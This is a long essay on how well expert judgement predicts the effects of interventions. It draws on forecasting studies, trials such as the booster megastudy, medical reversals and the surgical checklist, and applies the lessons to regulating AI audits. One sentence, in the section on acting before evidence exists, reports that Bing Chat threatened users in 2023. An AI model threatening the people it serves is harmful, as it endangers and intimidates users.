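Some researchers would give weight to expert judgement only once experts have stated it as a claim that could prove wrong. Suppose two experts both "somewhat agree" that audits are effective, but one gives an 80% chance that auditors will find a serious fault in at least one of the next ten models, and the other gives 20%. Their ratings are identical, although they disagree sharply about what audits will find. If the auditors find a fault, the first expert's squared error is 0.04 and the second's is 0.64. One result is weak evidence, but after 50 such questions it would be fairly clear whose judgement to trust.

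Words without numbers can hide very large disagreements. Morgan reports an exercise in which senior science advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency put probabilities on words such as "likely". The lowest probabilities they thought "likely" could cover differed by a factor of about 10,000. "Would effectively reduce" is no more precise than "likely", so there is little reason to expect AI experts to interpret it more consistently.

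The mathematician Roger Cooke has built a method on this principle. Experts answer test questions from their own field alongside the questions of interest, so researchers can check their accuracy against data (Colson and Cooke, *Expert Elicitation*, 2018). The ecologist Mark Burgman has long argued that qualifications and reputation are poor guides to accuracy, and that people who use expert advice should test the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, asks AI experts for probabilities of defined events and compares them with those of superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. In a 2017 article on government forecasting, CNAS, an American think tank, called for forecasts that are numerically precise, probabilistic and continuously updated.

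The most important forecasts about governance are the hardest to score. Scoring a forecast of how much an audit rule will reduce harm requires a fair comparison, such as similar countries without the rule, and results on harm may arrive long after the decision. Forecasts of how many companies will sign a code or let auditors in are quick to score, but skill at making them may not extend to forecasting harm. A regulator who trusted only scored forecasts could end up well informed about compliance but not about harm, and could come to favour measures whose results are easy to count.

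The methods also have less evidence behind them than their precision suggests. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* reviewed ways of obtaining numerical judgements from experts and found that almost none of the choices between methods had good empirical support. Scoring remains the only direct way to find out whether an expert is accurate. But unscored judgements may still contain information, and a regulator who has to act this year may have no others.

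### Ratings as expressions of support

On another reading, surveys like the one from 2023 were meant to find out which practices already had broad support, not to predict how well they would work. Schuett and colleagues asked what AI companies should do. They describe a path from practice to law: companies try out different practices, some become accepted as best practice, standards bodies write these down, and legislators eventually make them compulsory. Their survey was meant mainly to help with the second step. Agreement is useful there whether or not it tracks effectiveness, because companies and standards bodies find it easier to adopt what people in the field already accept. Schuett and colleagues called the high agreement "a feature, not a bug", since others could work out the details later.

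On this view, differences between groups show where resistance is likely. On the scale from −2 to 2, respondents from AI companies rated notifying a government before deployment 0.5 on average, compared with 1.5 for academics and 1.0 for civil society. They rated pausing development when a model shows dangerous capabilities 1.4 on average, compared with 1.9 for everyone else. Neither difference was statistically significant. If the differences are real, a legislator can expect company staff to accept these two measures less readily than others do, even though company staff supported the list as a whole more strongly.

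Experts' views on what to do can be worth collecting in their own right. *Critical complexity in environmental health practice* describes a European project on hazards such as flame retardants and nanoparticles. The project first asked experts how confident they were in the science. Gaps in knowledge had held up decisions, so it then asked which policy actions the experts considered justified given what was known. Answering that question takes a judgement about acceptable risk as well as knowledge of the science.

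But support among experts gives a measure only limited legitimacy. Schuett and colleagues chose whom to invite, and they recommend surveys of the public and participatory methods because they think creating best practices should be an inclusive process. Their respondents spoke for themselves, not their employers, so strong support from company staff doesn't commit a company to anything. The idea that expert support leads to adoption is a prediction, which researchers could test by checking whether highly rated practices spread faster than others.

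Support for a measure is also hard to separate from a prediction that it will work. Most people who say that companies should commission audits presumably expect audits to do some good, and many would change their minds if auditors never found anything. Reading ratings as support also fits some surveys better than others. Uuk and colleagues asked about effectiveness, so it is a mistake to treat their results as a measure of support.

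### Acting before the evidence exists

How much a regulator can do with uncertain ratings depends on how much evidence it needs before acting, which AI researchers have debated. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, argues that scientific understanding should inform AI policy, and that governments should require a high standard of evidence about a risk before adopting policies that commit them heavily.

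Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that too high a standard can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. Companies hold much of the information researchers would need and have little reason to publish it. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Harms that are easy to measure also get more attention than other harms. Casper and colleagues add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation for years.

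Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning a use. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by requiring them to assess risks and publish the results. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they consider it a reason to adopt process regulation, which would produce the missing evidence. Their 15 proposals include internal risk assessments, independent assessments and incident reporting. These three closely match the three measures that Uuk and colleagues' panel rated highest.

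The two sides agree on more than the titles of their articles suggest. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that Bommasani and his co-authors also called for incident reporting, evaluation and monitoring, but object that Bommasani's group did not say what regulators should do to bring these about. Bommasani also co-wrote the survey by Uuk and colleagues, which calls for data on incident rates, costs and safety outcomes.

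Regulators need stronger evidence for measures that cost more. Suppose a measure reduces risk by 10 points if it works and has no benefit if it doesn't. If its cost is equivalent to 1 point of risk reduction, adopting it makes sense when it has more than a 10% chance of working. If its cost is equivalent to 8 points, the chance has to be above 80%. A favourable survey might reasonably persuade a regulator that a reporting duty meets the 10% threshold, but it would be a weak basis for a costly ban.

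Measures meant to produce evidence still require predictions about their effects, however. A reporting duty yields useful evidence only if companies recognise incidents and report them honestly, and someone has time to read the reports. One of Uuk and colleagues' respondents warned of information overload. Casper and colleagues themselves say that common legal advice discourages companies from putting dangers in writing. They want public access and scrutiny in court to keep the required documents from becoming a formality. It is uncertain whether that would work, but a regulator could find out within a year or two by reading the reports, much sooner than it could detect a change in harm.

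### The questions that divide the views

Much of the disagreement is about whether experts can predict the effects of interventions at all. Researchers can test this in fields where trials have measured the effects, and accurate predictions there would support those who treat expert agreement as a guide to what works. But even if experts rank measures correctly, the ranking doesn't show whether any of them is worth its cost.

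Skill in other fields might not carry over to AI governance. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements*, a chapter on how experts reason, reports that their performance is surprisingly limited outside their narrow area. A specialist predicting the tenth trial of a school programme can draw on nine earlier results, but someone predicting the effect of the first audit law for advanced AI has to reason from aviation, finance or medicine, and may choose the wrong comparison.

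Why experts agree also matters. Their agreement deserves more trust if they have seen the same good evidence than if they keep hearing about the same measures. Experts who follow evidence should rate a little-known measure highly once they have seen results showing that it works well, while those who rely on familiarity should continue to prefer better-known measures.

Finally, the views differ on how much the way researchers question experts affects the experts' accuracy. If test questions and numerical forecasts make experts much more accurate, researchers should stop relying on agreement scales, even though the alternatives take more of the experts' time. If the gains are small, a quick survey is nearly as accurate, and the money that the slower methods would cost might do more good if governments spent it on studying the effects of the measures already adopted.

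## How well experts predict which interventions work in trials

Randomised trials are the clearest test of whether experts can predict the effects of an intervention. Researchers decide by chance who receives the intervention, so the difference in outcomes between those who do and those who don't estimates its effect. No one has tested an AI audit law this way, but social scientists have collected forecasts of the results of many trials over the past decade. Many of these trials test small interventions such as text-message reminders, though some test cash payments, psychotherapy or training programmes.

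### The largest collection of forecasts

The most extensive evidence comes from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers describe a study and invite others to predict its results. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyses all 100 projects posted there from 2020 to 2024. The projects drew 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects have produced results. More than 4,700 people took part, according to the platform's *Newsletters*. Projects posted in 2024 included studies of cash payments to people in Chicago and psychological support for mothers in Nigeria.

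The forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, but the average forecast was still "quite predictive" of the actual effect. In posts about the paper, Vivalt advises people who use such forecasts to cut the predicted effects by about half. For example, if the average forecast is that a programme will raise employment by ten percentage points, a rise of about five is a better guess. Optimism is only part of the reason for such a large cut. The highest forecasts in any set are high partly by chance, so they would need some reduction even if forecasters were right on average.

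Researchers chose which studies to post, and a third of the projects have no results yet. If studies with disappointing results take longer to appear, the true overestimation is larger than the estimate from the 66 projects. But the collection covers many more topics than any single trial, so it is better evidence of how well experts predict in general. The individual trials better show how large the errors can be and where they come from.

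### How much experts overstate effects

Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, compared experts with a null model, which predicts that every intervention has no effect. Three of the comparisons involved attempts to change people's behaviour:

- A 2021 experiment led by Katherine Milkman tested 53 ways of encouraging members of an American gym chain to exercise more. Forecasts came from 90 practitioners at behavioural science companies.
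- A 2022 experiment tested 22 sets of text messages encouraging Walmart customers to get a flu vaccine. The forecasters were 24 professors and graduate students.
- DellaVigna and Linos (2022) assembled 126 trials by two large American "nudge units", teams that test small changes such as rewording a letter. They asked 237 behavioural scientists to forecast 14 trials each.

The first two are megastudies, experiments that test many interventions on the same population at the same time. The null model's predictions were more accurate than the experts' in all three comparisons.

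| Trials | Average forecast | Average result | Experts' mean squared error | Null model's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym: extra visits per week | 2.5 | about 0.17 | 6.02 | 0.03 |
| Flu: extra vaccinations per 100 people | 4.5 | 2.1 | 64.24 | 4.80 |
| Nudge units: increase in percentage points | 4.98 | 1.61 | 54.59 | 7.48 |

The experts expected gym members to make two or three extra visits a week, but the average programme produced about one extra visit every six weeks. Bowen found that the experts had overestimated all 53 programmes, and that every overestimate was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

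Averaging the forecasts would remove much of the squared error that comes from disagreement between experts, but not the overstatement they share. Bowen's estimates of the average overstatement are 2.32 visits, 2.41 vaccinations and 3.37 percentage points, and their squares are 5.4, 5.8 and 11.4. Each square is larger than the entire error of the null model, which predicts zero, so the average forecast of even a very large panel would have been less accurate than the null model in all three cases. For the flu messages, the margin is small and could be due to chance.

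The flu forecasts are also less clearly optimistic than they appear in the table. *Megastudy scepticism* (Collins, 2022) reports that the scientists in that study underestimated the increase in vaccinations by about 25%. A few very high forecasts could explain why this conflicts with Bowen's figure, if Bowen's is a mean and Collins's reflects a typical forecast. The experts' forecasts must have varied widely, because an average overstatement of 2.4 is far too small to explain their squared error of 64.

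Experience running trials may reduce the tendency to overestimate effects. In the nudge-unit data, Bowen estimates that people who had run more than five such trials overstated effects by 2.2 points and those who had run none by about 3.6, but the difference could be due to chance. Collins reads the original study as showing that academics overestimated the effects while applied practitioners did not.

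In 2021 the White House worked with Uber and Lyft to offer people free rides to vaccination sites, without evaluating whether the rides helped. *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not* (Milkman, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) later tested a similar offer in a trial of 3.66 million CVS pharmacy patients who had already had their first COVID-19 vaccinations. Some patients received no message, and the rest received one of eight sets of text reminders about a booster. One set included a free return trip by Lyft.

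Among patients who received no message, 5.09% got the booster within 30 days. The plain reminder raised this by 1.01 percentage points and the reminder with a free ride by 0.97, so the ride added nothing measurable. After the trial, the researchers asked 163 behavioural scientists with PhDs to forecast its results. They expected the reminder with a free ride to raise vaccination by 6.6 points and the other reminders to raise it by about 3.4, which were nearly seven times and roughly three times the actual effects.

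These forecasts had some basis in evidence. Milkman and colleagues note that reminders had raised vaccination by as much as four percentage points in earlier studies, where more than 10% of people got vaccinated without one. The forecasters knew that the rate in this trial was about half that or less, but they may not have lowered their estimates enough. AI experts who reason from audits in finance or aviation could likewise overestimate the effect of AI audits if audits work better in those fields.

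### How a good ranking can lose to a prediction of zero

Bowen's results seem to conflict with the finding that average forecasts are quite predictive. But the null model can beat forecasts that rank every intervention correctly. Suppose the true effects are *τᵢ* and an expert forecasts exactly *k* times each of them. The expert's mean squared error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(k\tau_i-\tau_i)^2=(k-1)^2\times\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tau_i^2$$

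The sum on the right, divided by *n*, is the null model's mean squared error. The null model therefore has a lower error than the expert whenever *k* is greater than 2, even though the expert ranks the measures perfectly. Expert A in the earlier example forecast four times the true effect of each measure and had a mean squared error of 99, compared with 11 for the null model.

In Bowen's three comparisons, the average forecast was about 15 times the average result for the gym programmes, 2.1 times for the flu messages and 3.1 times for the nudge units. The experts overstated the effects so much that they would have done worse than the null model even if they had ranked the interventions perfectly. Bowen's test is therefore good evidence of overstatement, but it can't show whether the experts knew which interventions worked better.

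Which kind of accuracy matters depends on the decision. Going by the nudge-unit averages, an agency that needed a rise of three percentage points to cover the cost of redesigning its letters would have lost money if it had gone ahead based on the experts' forecast. Using the null model, it would have correctly decided against the redesign. But the null model could not help the agency choose between two versions of the letter, because it predicts the same result for both.

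### How well experts rank interventions

Experts' average forecasts can rank interventions well when the effects differ enough. In an experiment reported in *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2016), nearly 10,000 online workers alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes. The researchers divided them among 18 versions of the task that offered different motivations, such as payment per point, a donation to charity or a comparison with other workers. They showed academic experts the results for three versions and asked them to forecast the other 15. Of the 314 experts contacted, 208 forecast all 15.

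In DellaVigna and Pope's study, the average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results, and its ranking of the interventions had a correlation of 0.83 with the true ranking. The average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasters. Individual forecasters' rankings had an average correlation of only about 0.4 with the true ranking. Averaging the forecasts of as few as five experts improved accuracy substantially.

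This experiment was easier to forecast because each version had about 550 workers, which left little random noise in the results, and because the three known results showed forecasters roughly what scores to expect. Bowen found that a straight line through those three results, which assumed that workers respond only to money, forecast at least as well as the individual economists did. Part of the skill was therefore knowing that people work harder for more pay. The economists overstated some psychological effects here too. They expected a two-week delay in payment to reduce the average score by 71 points, but the score fell by only 25.

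*Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds* covers a wider range of interventions, including psychotherapy, teaching soft skills and providing information, with trials in Jordan, Kenya, Sweden and the United States. It uses 9,295 forecasts by 863 academics to test how often experts identify the better of two policies. Individuals were right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The average forecast of 30 experts was right 86% of the time.

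Averaging works well in these comparisons partly because overstating both policies' effects equally doesn't change which one ranks higher. The experts' remaining errors seem to have been largely independent. If the true differences between policies and the experts' errors both follow bell curves, and individual experts pick the better policy 65% of the time, then the average of 30 experts with independent errors should pick it about 89% of the time. The actual rate of 86% is only slightly lower. This calculation is rough, but it suggests that experts who all misjudge the size of effects in the same direction may still provide fairly independent evidence about which policy works better.

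Averaging experts' predictions doesn't help when most experts favour the same wrong intervention. In the booster study, the experts ranked the free ride first by about three percentage points. The trial was large enough for Milkman and colleagues to rule out, at the 95% level, that it was the best of the eight interventions.

Across all eight sets of reminders, the correlation between the experts' median forecasts and the actual effects was 0.24. This is much weaker evidence of poor ranking than the mistake about free rides, because with only eight interventions the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The effects were also close together, with the best and worst reminders differing by only 0.26 percentage points.

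The gym megastudy had similar problems. Its researchers concluded that outside observers could not predict which programmes would work best, but Collins considers that conclusion premature. Each practitioner forecast only three of the 53 programmes, and each programme received about five practitioner forecasts. The trial had roughly 1,000 participants per programme, enough to reliably detect differences of about 0.32 weekly visits or more, but the estimated effects ranged only from −0.03 to 0.40. Only 13 programmes differed significantly from any other. Experts with good judgement could easily have appeared to predict poorly in this test.

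In *Predicting Social Science Results*, Evans, Imai and Toussaert (2025) looked for patterns across 104 papers with more than 3,000 outcomes and 41,000 forecasters. They compared six ways of using a panel's forecasts to choose the better of two policies tested on the same outcome. Some of these methods beat guessing, but the researchers describe the forecasts as performing weakly to moderately in certain tasks.

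In a study of whether people return lost wallets, economists predicted that people would return 69% of wallets containing no money and 66% of those containing $94. The actual figures were 39% and 66%. The economists were right about the $94 wallets, but they expected adding money to lower the return rate slightly, and it raised the rate by 27 percentage points.

One of the six methods scores each policy by dividing the average forecast by the standard deviation of the forecasts, so a policy scores higher if forecasters expect a larger effect or agree more closely. Some of the six methods beat guessing, but that doesn't show that favouring agreement helps, and it can lead to a worse choice. In the earlier example, every expert expected measure X to cut a risk by 1%, while forecasts for measure Y were split and averaged 6%. Y's forecasts have a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points, so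 its score is about 1.2. X's forecasts don't vary, so its score is infinitely high and X ranks above Y, even though the average forecast for Y is six times as large.

Experts are also optimistic but partly informed when they predict whether published findings will hold up when a study is repeated. In one set of psychology studies that Bowen analysed, researchers gave the average finding a 54% chance of replicating, but only about 32% replicated. Evans and colleagues found a correlation of 0.47 between average survey forecasts and replication outcomes. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) reports a weaker correlation of 0.26 for more recent replications, which could be due to chance.

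### Which forecasters do better

Surveys on AI governance usually recruit people with a strong reputation or relevant expertise, but these qualities have been poor guides to who forecasts trial results well. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that academics were slightly more accurate than other forecasters, but experts in a study's field did no better than others. In the key-pressing experiment, professors with more citations were if anything less accurate, and having written a paper on the type of incentive being tested made no difference. PhD students did at least as well as the professors. The experts had expected highly cited colleagues to do better.

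Subject expertise did help in the pandemic forecasting tournaments. A specialist in a social trend may know how much it usually varies and what has changed it before. Predicting a trial's result requires estimating how much one intervention will change behaviour, and knowledge of the topic may not help with that.

The advantage of experts over laypeople also depends on the task. In *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy* (Grewenig, Gruendler and colleagues, 2026), 127 professional economists and 6,200 German households predicted the results of an experiment on education policy. The households were far less accurate than the economists about both average outcomes and treatment effects. In the booster study, laypeople overestimated the effect of every intervention by a factor of 6 to 21, compared with 2 to 7 for the experts.

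Laypeople have sometimes ranked interventions as well as experts or better. In the key-pressing experiment, the average forecast of 762 online workers had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the results, compared with 0.83 for the academics. The workers were much less accurate than the academics at predicting the size of the scores. They came from the same online marketplace as the people who performed the task, which may have helped them judge what would motivate others there. In the flu study, Collins reports a correlation of 0.6 between laypeople's forecasts and the results, while the scientists' forecasts showed no correlation. Academic training seems to help people estimate effect sizes more reliably than it helps them rank interventions.

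On the Social Science Prediction Platform, people who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate, which Vivalt attributes to a group of overconfident forecasters. But a given person's forecasts tended to be slightly more accurate when that person was more confident in them.

Suppose a cautious forecaster rates their confidence at 3 to 5 out of 10 and is usually wrong by about four points, while a bold one rates theirs at 7 to 9 and is usually wrong by about ten. Each may be slightly more accurate on the questions they feel surer about, but when both forecasters' answers are combined, the more confident answers are worse. A regulator who gave more weight to the experts who sounded most certain would rely more on the bold forecaster.

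Past accuracy is a better guide to who will forecast well. People who forecast one study well on the platform tended to do well on others, and DellaVigna and Vivalt identified a group of superforecasters among them. Motivated panel members who forecast regularly were also more accurate. Repeat forecasters outside the panel had no such advantage, so practice alone doesn't explain the panel members' accuracy.

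AI models now forecast trial results too, and their forecasts are more accurate than predicting no effect every time. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models researchers' registered study plans and compared the models' forecasts with results published after their training data ended. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts for 21 papers, with a mean squared error of 0.021 squared standard deviations, compared with 0.040 for always predicting zero. Actual effects rose by 0.86 units on average for each one-unit rise in the model's forecasts, so its forecasts needed far less shrinking than people's, which Vivalt recommends halving.

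The human and AI forecasts cover different studies, so these figures don't show how much better the model is. They do show that forecasts of trial results can beat a guess of zero, so it is less likely that the experts in Bowen's comparisons lost because the task was impossible. The models also had detailed plans, and their forecasts tended to be more accurate for studies with longer descriptions. By contrast, a survey statement about AI audits may be a single sentence.

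### Applying the results to AI governance

The trials give some support for ranking measures by a panel's average judgement, but considerable reason to distrust the panel's estimates of how much the measures will achieve. The trials also took place in settings that are easier to predict and study than AI governance. The booster trial measured its main outcome within 30 days, whereas the effects of an audit law might take years to appear.

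Serious harms are also too rare for most trials to detect a change in them. Suppose 2% of AI developers cause a serious incident in a normal year and audits would halve that rate. By the standard formula, a year-long trial would need about 2,300 developers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, but only a small number of companies train the most powerful models. By comparison, most message groups in the booster trial had nearly half a million patients each.

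AI governance measures have no common outcome by which to rank them. Researchers can rank 53 gym programmes by the number of visits they produce, but a bias audit and a safeguard against biological weapons prevent different harms. Ranking them requires a judgement about how much each harm matters. Experts could predict both effects perfectly and still disagree about which measure should rank higher.

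Experts on AI governance also have less evidence to work from than the forecasters in these trials. For most AI measures, nobody knows how often the harm would occur without them, and there are no earlier trials to consult. This probably makes estimates of the size of an effect less accurate, but it doesn't show whether they will be too high or too low. Halving an AI expert's estimate because people have overestimated the effects of text messages and training programmes would therefore be little more than a guess.

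In one respect, AI measures could be easier to rank than the reminders in the booster trial, which had almost the same effect. Some AI measures might prevent a great deal of harm and others none, and large differences are easier to see. But experts would still need to know where a measure is likely to fail between adoption and reduced harm. The trials provide little evidence on this, because most of them measure an early step, such as vaccinations or gym visits, and not how much illness the interventions prevent.

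Researchers could run comparable trials on the early steps of AI governance. For example, they could plant known faults in a set of models, randomly assign auditors different levels of access, and ask experts beforehand how many faults each group will find. This might take weeks and would provide the first direct evidence of whether experts on AI audits can predict what auditors detect.

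## Safety measures that professions endorsed before testing them

Whole professions adopt some safety practices on expert advice, often before anyone has tested them thoroughly. AI governance measures are more like these practices than like text-message reminders. Researchers later tested some of the practices in medicine, computer security and environmental regulation. Except in environmental regulation, experts rarely recorded numerical forecasts beforehand, so these cases are evidence of whether endorsed measures worked, but only indirect evidence of how well experts predict.

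### Drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats

A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system and cause extra beats, which sometimes develop into a fatal loss of rhythm. In the 1980s many cardiologists reasoned that suppressing the extra beats with drugs would prevent sudden deaths. In one American survey, about half of the 252 cardiologists who replied said they gave drugs for irregular heartbeats to patients with these extra beats. The survey only roughly indicates how many prescribed the drugs that later proved dangerous, because three-quarters of the cardiologists contacted didn't reply and the most common first choice was a beta blocker, a different type of drug.

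The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. Its researchers selected patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, then randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients assigned to a drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 assigned to a placebo (3.5%). *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* puts the risk of death on the drugs at 2.5 times the risk on placebo, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 4.5. The researchers stopped both drugs early.

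*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that the researchers continued with a third drug, moricizine, and tried to enrol patients more likely to have serious rhythm problems. They stopped that trial early too, after more patients died on the drug than on the placebo in the first two weeks.

The drugs suppressed extra heartbeats, as the cardiologists believed, but they were wrong to infer that this would reduce deaths. A safeguard that reduces the number of dangerous answers an AI model gives in tests could likewise fail to reduce harm if the tests don't reflect how people use the model to cause it.

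*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* contrasts two philosophers of medicine who disagree about why so many doctors accepted the inference. Jeremy Howick treats the case as a warning against trusting a plausible mechanism over trial statistics, while Bennett Holman emphasises the drug companies' financial interests. If Holman is right, the cardiologists agreed partly because they relied on the same biased source, so consulting more of them would not have corrected the error.

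Doctors may also have applied the result too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they extended the warning to patients with heart conditions that the trial had not studied.

### Expert advice and the trials behind it

The heartbeat drugs are a famous failure, so they can't show how often expert advice goes wrong. Antman, Lau and colleagues (1992), in *A comparison of results of meta-analyses of randomized control trials*, studied the whole field of heart attack treatment. For each treatment, they pooled the results of the randomised trials again every time a new trial appeared. They then compared the pooled evidence available at each date with the advice experts were giving in textbooks and review articles.

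Pooling trials can reveal an effect that no single trial detects. Suppose a treatment cuts the death rate from 10% to 8%, and each trial has 500 patients in each group. The standard error of the difference is about 1.8 percentage points, so a typical trial can't distinguish the effect from chance. Pooling ten such trials reduces the standard error to about 0.6 points, which makes the benefit clear. An expert who read the ten papers one at a time might remember ten inconclusive results.

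Experts were slow to recommend some treatments that worked. The James Lind Library's *Systematic reviews of clinical trials* reports Antman and colleagues' finding that more than half of experts began to recommend clot-dissolving drugs only 13 years after pooled trials could have shown that the drugs save lives. The delay was ten years for antiplatelet drugs, which help prevent clots. In 1987 the *Oxford Textbook of Medicine* still described the benefits of dissolving clots as unproven, five years after a systematic review had shown that the treatment lowered the risk of death.

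Some experts also kept recommending treatments that had no effect on deaths or might increase them. The experts erred in both directions, unlike the forecasters who overestimated nearly every gym programme, so halving every expert's estimate would not have helped a hospital decide which treatments to use.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts, because few doctors in the 1970s knew how to pool trial results. But the experts had relevant trials to read, and their advice still lagged far behind the evidence.

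### How often tests overturn established practice

In *A decade of reversal*, Prasad and colleagues (2013) reviewed every original article that one leading medical journal published from 2001 to 2010 and found 363 that tested an established practice. The practice was no better than a lesser treatment in 146 of these (40.2%), which they call a reversal, and better in 138 (38.0%). The remaining 79 were inconclusive.

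The 40% figure is best read as the failure rate for established medical practices that someone thought worth checking. Researchers are more likely to test a practice when they doubt it, and a leading journal may prefer surprising results. Nobody knows the failure rate among untested practices, but it could be much lower. Suppose a profession has 1,000 established practices, and researchers test the 100 they doubt and find that 40 fail. If 5% of the other 900 would also fail, the overall failure rate is 85 in 1,000, or 8.5%.

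The same journal published much better results for new practices. Prasad and colleagues counted 981 articles on them, of which 756 (77%) found an improvement on standard care. Most new treatments have passed earlier tests before they reach a large trial, and researchers may be less likely to submit disappointing results to a leading journal, so this figure doesn't show that new ideas are usually better than old ones.

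Many professionally accepted measures failed, even in a field that runs many trials and employs specialists to interpret them. That failure rate is no reason to expect any particular AI measure to fail, but it makes it hard for a regulator to treat wide support as a substitute for a test.

### The surgical checklist from pilot to mandate

Safety procedures, like most AI governance measures, depend far more than drugs do on how an organisation carries them out. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist is a good example because researchers have studied it both in a closely supported pilot and after a government pressed every hospital to adopt it.

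Surgical teams use the 19-item checklist before, during and after an operation to confirm aloud details such as the patient's identity, allergies and the number of sponges used. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested it in eight hospitals around the world (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, 2009). The share of patients who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. The WHO estimated that worldwide use could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year. Britain's National Health Service began a nationwide programme within weeks.

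From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of operations before each hospital introduced a checklist with three months afterwards.

| | Pilot | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
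| Operations studied | 7,688 | 215,711 |
| Deaths, before and after | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Complications, before and after | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant, so both could be due to chance. If deaths had fallen by the same proportion as in the pilot, about 350 fewer patients would have died in the three months after adoption. The actual fall corresponds to about 60 fewer deaths.

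The checklist may still have had an effect, since the results are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. If the checklist caused even the small fall in mortality that Urbach and colleagues measured, that would justify a procedure that takes a few minutes. But the results rule out a benefit nearly as large as the one that had persuaded hospitals around the world to adopt it.

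Supporters of the checklist mostly blamed poor implementation. Ontario's hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape considered that figure implausible in an editorial, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Ontario didn't require formal team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals had some special programme to introduce the checklist. In a reply published by Longwoods, a Canadian healthcare publisher, people who had helped introduce the checklist across Canada objected to the study's methods and feared that the study would harm patients.

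The pilot hospitals had much more help than Ontario's. Each had a local investigator to lead the project, backing from management and a full-time data collector. Each used the checklist in only one to four operating rooms, and the lead researchers visited every site. Even so, teams carried out all six tracked safety steps for only 56.7% of patients, up from 34.2%. Ontario's reported 98% therefore probably measures something much less demanding than full use.

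Haynes and the surgeon Atul Gawande defended the checklist against Urbach and the surgeon Justin Dimick in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019), a debate in the medical journal BMJ. Haynes and Gawande also objected that the Ontario study examined results too soon and included many minor operations that patients rarely die from. Neither objection is very strong. The pilot began collecting its results in the first week of use, whereas the Ontario study waited three months, and longer periods gave similar results. Among Ontario patients who stayed in hospital, deaths fell from 1.71% to 1.58%, still a small and statistically insignificant change.

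Supporters' best evidence for the surgical checklist comes from Scotland, where a carefully supported national programme accompanied a 39% fall in deaths after surgery. Deaths among patients who didn't have operations did not fall similarly, so a general improvement in care is a less likely explanation. But the programme included more than the checklist, so it is difficult to say how much the checklist contributed.

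In South Carolina, deaths fell by 22% in hospitals that completed a voluntary training programme built around the checklist, but not in other hospitals. Urbach and Dimick attribute results like this to selection, because hospitals that finish such a programme might have improved anyway. Haynes and Gawande accept that teams able to improve are the most likely to use the checklist well, but argue that these teams still need tools.

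The same problem affects comparisons between patients. In a Dutch hospital, the odds of death fell only for patients whose teams completed the whole checklist. Completing it may have saved lives, or teams may have skipped items when a patient was close to death. At the time of the debate, the only published randomised trial covered two hospitals. It found fewer complications but no statistically significant fall in deaths, and Urbach and Dimick criticised it for excluding patients whose teams hadn't used the checklist.

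Poor implementation probably explains part of the gap between the pilot and Ontario. This defends the checklist much better than the decision to mandate it, because a government that requires a procedure gets the version that ordinary hospitals carry out. Experts who assume good execution when they rate AI measures, as Uuk and colleagues' panel did, are judging something closer to the pilot than to Ontario.

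### Incident reporting in aviation and hospitals

Incident reporting, which that panel rated highest, owes its strong reputation to aviation. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

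In 1976 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA set up a national reporting system. Pilots and air traffic controllers send reports to NASA, which can't punish them. NASA removes identifying details, looks for hazards and issues alerts. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. This design addresses two obvious reasons people don't report, fear of punishment and having no one useful to tell.

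It is hard to say how many accidents the system has prevented. Flying became much safer over the following decades, but airlines also gained better engines, cockpit warnings about approaching terrain and more realistic simulators. No comparable group of airlines went without the reporting system. The evidence for the system is mainly examples of hazards that reports revealed. These are good evidence that reporting can work, but they are a poor guide to the size of its effect.

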